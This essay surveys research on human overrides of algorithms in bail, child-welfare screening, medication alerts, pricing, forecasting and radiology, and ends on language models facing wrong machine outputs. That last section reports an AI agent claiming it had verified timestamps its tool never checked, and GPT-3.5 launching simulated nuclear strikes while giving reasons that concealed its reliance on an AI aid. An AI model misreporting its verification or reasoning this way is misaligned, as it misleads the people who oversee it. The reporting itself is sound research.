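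The judges detained about a sixth of the defendants without making the released group any safer. Of those they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to somewhat more misconduct in total, about 147 defendants in every 1,000 compared with 132, because more people would have been free.

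A different goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates, does not explain the judges' results well. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each offense by its cost to society. Luck is not a good explanation either, because a judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in later cases.

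The judges also saw the algorithm's recommendation before deciding, so their overrides are not a record of independent opinions. In a separate bail study, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. Override counts leave out any cases in which a judge had doubts but was swayed by the recommendation.

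### What the better judges used

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The better group contained every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, a generous cutoff that probably included some judges who were no better than the algorithm. Even so, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

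The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions from those inputs alone. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. As in the expertise test described earlier, this suggests that the better judges had useful information beyond the inputs. When the weaker judges departed from their usual pattern, they mostly added errors.

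The judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could examine most of what the judges had known. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release defendants charged with violence against an adult, or for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, although both of these facts did predict misconduct.

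In a survey of 28 of the judges, those in the better group said they gave more weight to mental health, drug and alcohol problems and financial resources, and less to race. The question was about setting cash bail, where finances matter because a judge who doesn't know what a defendant can pay may set an amount that keeps a low-risk person in jail or lets a high-risk person out.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, usually after a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the rate fell by about 10 points for non-white defendants and under 1 point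 for white defendants. Misconduct did not detectably improve as a result.

These differences fit the idea that good overrides depend on relevant facts, but they explain only part of the gap. How the judges usually weighed the recorded facts accounts for about 1 point of the weaker group's 3.5-point disadvantage and almost none of the better group's advantage. The better judges may have combined facts in ways the model missed, or noticed details the researchers did not code.

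There was also no simple rule for choosing good judges. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges belonged to the better group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to belong to it.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

Unlike the bail algorithm, which worked as its designers intended, the screening tool at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a technical fault that let researchers see how people respond to wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016.

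The tool uses government records on the family to produce a score from 1 to 20, and call workers decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that the authorities will remove a child is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. The fault made some database searches wrongly return zeros, as if the records showed no relevant history. Most of the resulting scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been.

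Call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators in almost 60% of the cases where the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these decisions, since they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the other families in that range. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers sent investigators to families who should have had the mandatory label about as often as to families who had it.

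Workers were less successful at rejecting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labeled mandatory and 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some justified overrides, but it can't explain the pattern at lower scores, where workers didn't need approval.

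Workers were using the scores, since their decisions changed when the tool arrived. The county still investigated about 45% of calls, but among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers' resistance to wrong scores therefore can't be explained by their ignoring every score.

The workers knew things the tool did not because they had heard the caller and could open the family's records, where the information that the faulty searches had missed was still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate these two sources. Normally, a parent's past contact with the welfare system would not count as outside knowledge, because the tool was supposed to have it. The fault removed it from the inputs, so a worker who looked it up could supply what was missing without knowing that the software had failed.

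The call workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they already knew how to read the records. Staff who see a score from the start may not develop the habit of reading them. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers they didn't need to open the records.

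### Overridden medication alerts

Doctors override machines far more often than judges or call workers do. When they order a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy, a dangerous interaction with another drug, or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of such alerts.

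In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians later compared overrides with the patients' charts and clinical guidelines. The share they judged appropriate was above 80% in the studies of allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 84% for drug interactions and from 12% to 87.5% for kidney warnings. The reviewers usually agreed with one another. The wide ranges probably reflect differences in the hospitals' alert systems and the reviewers' standards, as well as in the doctors' judgment.

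The systems usually prompt users for a reason, so the overrides can be sorted by the kind of outside knowledge behind them. Most of the examples in the table come from Poly and colleagues. The repeated measurement example comes from *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease, where it was the most common reason, at 23% of responses.

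| Kind of knowledge | Reasons that doctors recorded |
|---|---|
| Case facts | The patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, is not pregnant, or has a newer laboratory result |
| Background knowledge | New evidence supports the treatment, or an allergy to one drug rarely extends to the other |
| Failure knowledge | The medication list is out of date, or the system misread the prescription |
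| Independent channel | A consultant advised the treatment (if the consultant assessed the patient separately) |
| Active test | The doctor will repeat the blood-pressure measurement |
| No outside knowledge | The doctor will monitor the patient or adjust the dose, or has no reasonable alternative |

The last row contains some of the most common reasons, and none of them is a claim that the alert is wrong. A doctor who promises to monitor a patient accepts that the danger may be real and proposes to manage it. That can be sensible, but only if the monitoring happens.

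Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts took the precautions they had promised. They examined 496 overrides from primary care practices in Massachusetts, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. But in 121 of those cases the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, and the charts showed that only 43 (36%) had ordered the necessary test in time. Of 35 who had promised to adjust the dose, 21 (60%) did so.

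Claims that a patient had already tolerated the combination held up better than promises to monitor. In 63 of 78 cases (81%), the patient had been on the newer drug long enough for its level in the body to stabilize. This doesn't show that doctors were more honest about past tolerance, since the other claim was a promise about the future. But reviewers should treat the two differently, because a colleague can check a claim of past tolerance before the patient takes another pill and can't check a promise to monitor until later. These clinicians overrode alerts unusually often, so their colleagues may have done better.

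A good reason to override an alert can also have little influence on the decision. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analyzed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the same drug before, which is a good reason to doubt the warning. Yet doctors also overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of having taken the drug, and 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions.

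Doctors at the hospital said they often expected a false alert and picked a meaningless reason to get past it. Most of their overrides may still have been correct, since 90% of the alerts concerned a drug only related to the one on the patient's allergy list. But the decision to override barely depended on the patient's history, so the high override rate is poor evidence that doctors were using what they knew. Their routine dismissal of alerts resembles the Boland Hall residents' habit of sleeping through the fire alarm.

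Clinicians were much more selective in overriding alerts that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of common painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 of these alerts. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had used such painkillers before, but only 4% for those who had not. The difference shows that a patient's history can strongly affect the decision when clinicians have not fallen into the habit of dismissing every alert. It doesn't prove that the overrides were safe, because a patient may have taken a painkiller without tolerating it well.

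Doctors dismissed too many alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that they overrode 78% of these alerts, and that reviewers found only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29%) appropriate. In most of the appropriate ones, the patient's kidney function had dipped or fluctuated only temporarily. A doctor can confirm this fact about the patient by looking at a series of test results instead of the single low one that set off the alert.

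The reviewers' judgments have some connection to what happened to patients. In one study that Poly and colleagues summarize, the drug harmed patients after 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate overrides of dose alerts, compared with 1.3 of every 100 appropriate ones. Such figures cannot show how many patients missed a useful drug because a doctor accepted a false alert. As with detained defendants, nobody sees what would have happened if the doctor had overridden the alert.

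### Managers who change prices

A company can get around the problem of unseen outcomes by letting managers propose overrides as usual, then carrying out some and blocking others at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two such experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, covering about 700,000 products in all.

Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for each product in each country and chooses a discount of up to 70%. Category managers, who specialize in a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a larger discount. They may know about a new trend before it shows up in the sales data. But unlike the algorithm, they have to set the same discount in every country.

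The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only the half of the managers' proposals whose predicted profit margins compared least favorably with those at the algorithm's prices. Blocking these proposals raised prices by 30% and reduced sales by 65%, but increased profits by 237%. The percentage increase in profits was so large partly because some products would have lost money at the managers' prices, which made the total profit used as the baseline small.

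The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered about 650,000 products, regardless of how good the managers' proposed price changes were predicted to be. Among products whose prices managers had tried to change, blocking the changes reduced revenue by 38% on average and had no clear average effect on profit. Blocking the more promising half of the proposals reduced profit. Blocking the less promising half appeared to increase it, as in the first experiment, but this time the increase could have been due to chance.

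The company could therefore use its existing forecast to predict which overrides to accept. This is surprising if a manager's main contribution is information that the forecast lacks. Huelden and colleagues suggest that some proposals sacrifice so much margin that no plausible insight could make up for it, often because a discount that suits one country is wrong for another. A forecast can identify those proposals without any information about fashion.

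The paper offers a different explanation for the good proposals. The algorithm operates under safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. A manager can exceed those limits and use the forecast to confirm that doing so looks profitable. Some of the managers' success may therefore have come from permission to act on information the algorithm already had. The experiments measured the effect of the overrides but didn't record the reason for each one, so they can't show how much of the effect came from private knowledge. They also lasted only about two weeks, which may be too short to show the benefit of clearing stock before a season ends.

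Other business records give less reason for optimism about unrestricted overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic restocking, store managers repeatedly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not recommend.

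Firms can also use what managers know without letting them override the final decision. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants might have information that the company's software lacked. Drawing on their experiment, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that buyers could choose which products to stock and the algorithm could then decide how to distribute them among stores. The algorithm would use the buyers' knowledge of the market, and the buyers would have more time to negotiate with suppliers and look for new products.

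### Specific facts and general impressions

The hotline workers seem to have done much better than the bail judges, though the results are hard to compare because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that was working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers followed wrong scores less than right ones, not whether workers could beat the tool when it worked. The judges, too, might have noticed if their algorithm had begun treating people with long criminal records as first offenders. The clinic results are even harder to compare with either study, because the reviewers there mostly judged the doctor's reason instead of measuring how the decision turned out.

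Hotline workers also had more opportunity than bail judges to find useful information that was missing from the score. A worker could listen to a caller and then look up the family, and the fault had left important facts out of some scores. A bail judge had a short report that listed all of the algorithm's inputs and a few extra details, so a judge who raised or lowered the estimated risk because of a criminal record would often have been counting the record twice.

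Specific facts seem to support better overrides than general impressions, although none of these studies compared the two directly. The strongest examples are a temporary dip in kidney function, a record that the patient had taken the drug safely, and a family history that a faulty search had missed. Each is relevant to the case and could be confirmed by a second person. The weaker judges' reaction to a violent crime by somebody else is closer to a general impression, since it made them see unrelated defendants as more dangerous.

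But a fact can be specific and easy to check and still be nearly useless. An out-of-state address is as easy to verify as a broken leg, but it is only modestly connected with misconduct, and the weaker judges gave it too much weight. To improve overrides, a court could tell its judges which extra facts had predicted misconduct among the people they released, a kind of feedback that Angelova and colleagues suggest.

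It is also too early to dismiss impressions entirely, because most of the better judges' advantage remains unexplained, and some of it may come from a sense of the case that they could not have written down. But a weaker judge may feel just as sure, and nobody can tell the two apart without a long record of results. Even with several years of data, the researchers could sort the judges only roughly.

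Many of the useful facts missing from the algorithm were already in the organization's own files. The Birmingham hospital had a record of every dose its patients had received, but its allergy alerts did not use that history. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts by presuming that patients can tolerate a drug they have received before. With fewer false alerts to dismiss, doctors would have more reason to read the rest.

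The presumption would sometimes be wrong. Poly and colleagues describe a doctor who overrode an alert about a patient's recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. The patient then developed a rash. A hospital could reduce this risk by still showing the alert when the recorded reaction was severe or had occurred after the last safe dose.

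## Experiments on how people combine outside knowledge with machine advice

Records of real overrides rarely show what the overseer knew, or what the best decision would have been given that knowledge. In experiments, researchers choose which facts the algorithm receives and which only the person sees, and they use cases whose answers they already have. They can then calculate how well someone could do by combining all the information correctly, and compare that with how well people actually do.

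### Averaging two forecasts

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to predict demand for 20 products. Participants could see an algorithm's predictions, and they sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers expected them to blend their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions:

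final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

They call this habit naive advice weighting because the weight w stays the same from one prediction to the next, whether or not the person knows anything useful about the product.

In an invented example, an algorithm forecasts a café's sandwich sales from the weekday, the price and past sales. The manager also knows about street festivals, which add 60 sales. But the manager judges the effects of weekday and price less accurately than the algorithm, and guesses 20 too high.

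| | Ordinary day | Festival day |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 180 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 110 | 140 |
| Algorithm's forecast, adjusted only for the festival | 100 | 160 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 160 |

Averaging leads the manager to order 10 sandwiches too many on the ordinary day and 20 too few on the day of the festival. The manager used the same rule both times, but an observer might diagnose automation bias from the festival order alone, or distrust of algorithms from the ordinary order alone.

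Even the best fixed weight for routine cases can be badly wrong in the rare case where the outside fact matters. The manager's own forecast should get no weight on an ordinary day and 75% on the festival day. If festivals happen on one day in a hundred, the fixed weight that gives the smallest average squared error is about 10%. That would add only 8 sandwiches to the festival order when the manager needs 60 more.

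Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tended to average in this way, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Participants relied too much on the algorithm when their private information was valuable and too little when it was not.

### Asking only for the missing piece

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, without having to explain how it used them, and prediction error fell by 25%. A list of inputs lets people check whether the algorithm already uses the fact they have in mind. The child-abuse hotline workers had found this hard to tell.

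The third experiment tried to stop people from averaging by encouraging them to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information. This reduced error by 34%. With this approach, the café manager would estimate how many more sandwiches the café will sell because of the festival, rather than estimating total sales.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong had proposed much the same question in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), as a way for a company to collect its staff's knowledge. They call the answer a "private information adjustment." They prove that asking for this adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because people make random errors. In the café example, the manager's forecast of 180 contains a mistake about the weekday and price that the algorithm doesn't make, and asking only about the festival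 leaves that mistake out. A mistake about the festival would remain either way.

Other researchers have improved results by letting people supply information and leaving the final calculation to a formula. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarizes 39 *Management Science* papers, describes a method by Flicker (2025) that takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for bias and turns it into a range of likely demand. In eight experiments, including some in which the private information was an image or a sound, this method outperformed both the managers' own orders and the comparison algorithms. In a field experiment at a US car-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues found that letting people adjust the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most with certain kinds of product, including those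 with little sales history, for which the algorithm had the least data.

### House prices and missing features

If listing an algorithm's inputs helps people, reminding them which information it lacks might help too. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 664 people in the United States, who predicted the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant saw eight features of a house and a model's predicted price. The researchers had built the model without three of those features: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. Leaving them out lowered the model's accuracy from 81% to 70%.

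Everyone practiced on 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing features would raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half. Otherwise participants could have done well by always guessing above the model. One group received no prompt. A second group saw a message at the start that named the three features the model lacked. A third group saw the same message and then a reminder beside every house, with the three features highlighted.

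The constant reminders changed how participants made their predictions, especially the 172 who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online. Without the reminders, many in this group seem to have ignored the model and judged the features themselves. One participant wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all," partly because the model was missing information. With a reminder beside each house, experienced participants more often started from the model's figure and adjusted it for the bathrooms and materials, which is roughly what Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend.

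But neither the initial message nor the constant reminders significantly improved accuracy compared with no prompt. On average, participants came about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model did. This advantage was about $17,500 with no prompt, $15,600 with the initial message and $20,200 with constant reminders. Among less experienced participants, the initial message alone increased errors. Knowing that the model was missing something may have encouraged them to change its predictions without helping them decide by how much.

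This is less encouraging than the 25% improvement from listing an algorithm's features, but participants in the house-price study needed less help. With only eight features and 12 practice rounds, even people who received no prompt learned to use the bathrooms and the materials rating. Holstein and colleagues suggest that prompts might matter more when there are too many features to inspect one by one. An overseer with a crowded control-room display is closer to that situation.

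A fact can be missing from a model's inputs and still add almost nothing to its accuracy. The type of heating was a good predictor of price by itself, but adding it to the model would have improved accuracy by less than 1%, because the model's existing features already contained most of the same information. A list of missing inputs would therefore have included heating without showing how little it added. Prompted beginners paid attention to heating during practice but had stopped by the test, probably with the help of feedback.

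### Radiologists, X-rays and patient histories

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied professionals doing something close to their normal work. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The model was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image, so the history was outside knowledge.

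A patient's history can clarify an ambiguous image. A cloudy patch on a lung might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

For each condition, radiologists used a slider to estimate its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or center of the chest.

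Seeing the history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' judgment. The AI predictions made no significant difference on average, even though the model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The history helped about as much whether or not the radiologists saw the AI prediction.

The benefit of the history is less certain than it looks. The five specialists had read it too, so it may have brought radiologists' judgments closer to theirs partly because both groups were using the same notes. The specialists' verdict was not a record of who turned out to be ill, though it was probably a better guide to the patient's condition than any one radiologist's opinion.

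The AI predictions did not help radiologists on average because the gains in some cases canceled out the losses in others. The radiologists moved their estimates toward the model's, closing 18% of the average gap. This improved their answers when the model was confident that a condition was absent, but worsened them when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle of the range. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

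### Counting the same shadow twice

Someone who combined evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, after receiving more of it. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues compared readings of the same X-ray by the same radiologist with and without the AI's prediction. One group read all its cases first without the AI and then with it. In another, radiologists waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, so that they would be less likely to remember their first answer. The researchers then fitted an equation based on Bayes' rule:

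log(reported odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A radiologist who combined the AI's prediction with their own reading correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI (b) and their own reading (d), and would use a likelihood ratio that allowed for what they had already seen. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Radiologists therefore gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect.

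Automation neglect (giving the AI's prediction too little weight) wastes information, but it can't explain why some answers got worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who make only this mistake adjust their answers in the right direction but not far enough, so any change they make to a decision improves it. Some answers got worse because radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

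Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based only on the same shadow. The radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%, because the AI's prediction adds no new evidence. Taken by itself, though, the AI's prediction is evidence of illness, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If the radiologist treated it as independent and gave it full weight, the estimate would rise to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it would rise to about 40%.

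Now suppose the radiologist is undecided, at 50%, and the AI puts the chance at 2%. If that prediction were independent evidence, the chance should fall to about 16%. With the estimated weights, it falls only to 39%. The same habits can make a radiologist react too much to AI predictions that repeat what they have already seen and too little to predictions that add new information.

The experiment shows the first of these errors. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyzes this neglect of overlap theoretically, as one way AI assistance can worsen a person's decisions.

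The radiologists had already received something like Balakrishnan and colleagues' first remedy. They read in the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray, saw 50 examples of its output, and took a comprehension test, but this was not enough. This is probably because the café manager can separate the festival from everything else, while a radiologist forms one impression from the image and the notes together. Asking radiologists only how much the patient's cough should change the AI's estimate might help, but this experiment did not test that.

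Even a perfect combination of the AI's and a radiologist's assessments would have improved accuracy fairly modestly. One common measure of accuracy is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it. The AI scored 0.85 on this measure, and the best combination of the AI with a radiologist who had seen the patient's history scored 0.88. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best combination would have been more accurate than 86%.

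Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Their rule for assigning cases uses the AI's own prediction, so it can't pick out a patient whose notes contain a decisive fact when the AI finds nothing unusual in the X-ray.

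### Too much confidence in one's own evidence

People may give a machine too little weight because they distrust it or because they overrate what they know themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a study of fact-checking by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions mostly because they thought their own information was more precise than it was. The radiology results are consistent with this, since few participants described the AI as inaccurate. The paper also cites later work by Martin (2026), in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from AI predictions. Showing overseers their own track record may therefore help more than publishing the machine's.

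Experience might help, because experienced workers know more that the machine doesn't. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied corporate IT support staff who resolved "help tickets," or reports of technical problems such as a server failure. They compared how many tickets each worker resolved with the existing system and with a new tool that listed the most likely solutions.

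Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. Both the newest and the most experienced workers tended to ignore its advice when it was correct, but apparently for different reasons. New workers could not judge which suggestions were good or how to use them. The most experienced workers, who were the best equipped to spot the tool's mistakes, said in interviews that they understood the company's complex systems better than the tool did and would be accountable if its advice had unintended consequences.

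Allen and Choudhury attribute this to the opposing effects of ability and aversion. As workers gain experience, their ability to judge the advice grows quickly at first and then levels off, while their aversion to it keeps growing. Workers with moderate experience therefore have most of the ability and less of the aversion than the most experienced workers. The experiment did not control what each worker knew beyond the tool's data, so it is better evidence about who accepts advice than about the value of outside knowledge.

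National security professionals showed a similar reluctance in a forecasting experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), which Allen and Choudhury cite. They heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, and their accuracy suffered. But experience did not reliably predict which radiologists gained from the AI or which bail judges made good overrides.

The accountability that made senior IT workers cautious could make an overseer of alerts either more or less likely to override them, regardless of whether the machine is right. A worker who expects blame for a bad software fix has a reason to reject the tool's suggestion, but a night operator who expects blame for missing a real leak has a reason to accept even a doubtful alarm.

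### Designing advice for someone who knows more

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) examines which recommendations most improve the decisions of a person who has private information and may not comply. Designers usually build an algorithm to give the best answer from its own data, as though nobody else will be involved. In the paper, the algorithm can recommend one of two actions or make no recommendation.

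A review of 53 articles that compared a person, an algorithm and the two together found that the combination did best in only 16. A later analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks.

McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 simulated hiring decisions. Different participants received recommendations from different algorithms. Participants did better when the algorithm was designed to complement their judgment than when it was designed to make the best hiring decisions on its own. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. Participants who used it outperformed both people working without advice and the best algorithm working alone.

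An algorithm of this kind should learn from the mistakes that unassisted people make. If recruiters already recognize excellent applicants, an algorithm adds little by recommending them. It can help more with applicants whom recruiters often misjudge. Designers of an alert system could do something similar if they had records of which alerts people handle badly without help, though they would have few examples of rare events.

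Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky are less optimistic about combining human knowledge with machine advice. The best policy they found lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to people, along with its prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. The policy is also dangerous when the AI is confidently wrong, because no person would see those cases. In 1983 it would have removed Petrov from the decision, since his console gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

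### From forecasts to urgent alerts

The results should carry over best to frequent, unhurried decisions such as medication warnings. Doctors see many of these, can look up the patient's history, and sometimes learn whether an override was safe. A hospital could list the facts the alert already uses and ask the doctor only for what is missing, such as whether the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction.

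Rare and urgent alerts differ from these experiments in ways that could make people's judgment worse. The radiologists had no time limit and spent almost three minutes on each patient on average. The people predicting house prices learned from 12 correct answers. Missile-warning officers have no comparable practice with real attacks and may have only minutes to decide. The experiments also gave participants accurate private facts in a convenient form. An officer has to think of asking where a foreign leader is, find out, and judge how far to trust the answer.

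The stakes also differ from those in a control room. Participants who predicted house prices competed for a $6 bonus, and some of the radiologists could earn $120 for accurate probabilities. Neither bonus penalized misses more than false alarms. A 34% reduction in forecasting error therefore doesn't show how many disasters a control room would prevent, or how many true alerts its staff would wrongly dismiss.

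Averaging would be a worse mistake with alerts than with demand forecasts. In the earlier crisis example, a satellite alert alone put the chance of an attack at 91%, and a ground radar alert alone would put it at about 8%. An officer who averaged the two would say 50%. But because the radar is independent of the satellite, the two alerts together raise the chance to 99.99%. A weighted average can't exceed the higher of the two figures, so it can't reflect two sources confirming each other. Averaging would also give too little weight to the foreign leader's visit, which makes an attack seem almost impossible before the alert. Averaging that near-zero chance with the satellite's 91% gives about 45%, while the correct figure is 28%. The experiments measured averaging only in demand forecasts, so it is unknown whether officers do the same with alerts.

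A hurried officer would probably count the same evidence twice when two alarms come from one sensor. Trained radiologists made this mistake even though they had plenty of time and clear instructions about what the AI had seen. An alert display could reduce the risk by showing which readings produced the alert, so that the overseer doesn't take one of them as confirmation.

In most of these experiments, the advice was a number or a fixed recommendation that people could not discuss. Someone using a language model could tell it the missing fact and ask for a new estimate. The model would then have to combine the fact with the original alert, giving the fact its proper weight instead of defaulting to the alert's confident figure.

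## Whether AI models contest a confident but wrong machine output

A language model could also do the officer's or the doctor's job of reading an alert and deciding whether to act on it. To override a wrong alert, the model needs a reason to doubt it and must act on that reason. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models often fail to act on such a reason. They can have the right answer, and sometimes write it down, but still report the machine's wrong one. Few of these experiments involve alarms, and most instead give a model a false search result or calculation. These resemble a confident false alert because nothing marks them as errors.

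### What a model knows when an alert arrives

Researchers call what a language model learns from its large body of training text "parametric knowledge," because the model's parameters, or numerical settings, store it. Of the five kinds of outside knowledge, training is best at providing background knowledge, such as the fact that a nuclear first strike would probably involve more than five missiles. Training also provides failure knowledge about familiar equipment, such as ionization smoke alarms, but it ends on a fixed date, so it can't cover a sensor installed last week.

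The model doesn't know the facts of a case unless someone supplies them. In October 1960, for example, it would not have known that Khrushchev was in New York. It can check an alert against a second instrument, or send messages to test it, only if its developers have given it that access. Its background knowledge can also be out of date, so it might reject a true report of something that happened after its training.

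A model also needs to account for what a tool checks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) hold back when they should not act. It describes a failure by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The agent called a tool for verifying "wellness evidence," which did not assess whether the reported locations were plausible. It then concluded that "timestamps have been verified and are in full alignment."

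### A simulated nuclear crisis

One survey experiment put people and language models in a position much like Petrov's. The 113 human participants read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each. Each crisis included 25 early-warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in communications. Participants estimated the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

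Some participants had only the indicators. Others also saw risk assessments that they believed came from an AI system trained on military data, though the experimenter controlled their content. For one group, this decision aid was reliable in all four practice crises. For another, the aid gave an unreasonably high warning in one of the four. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested low risk, but the aid put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

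In the fifth crisis, 8.8% of people without the aid launched a strike, compared with 31.4% of those with the reliable aid and 9.1% of those whose aid had failed earlier. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the same survey ten times in each condition. Neither launched a strike without the aid. With the reliable aid, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of its runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Both launched much less often when the aid had failed earlier.

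GPT-3.5 often gave a misleading reason for launching. In five of its nine launches, it described the indicators themselves as high-risk and did not mention the aid, so a reader would have thought the model had reached the decision by itself.

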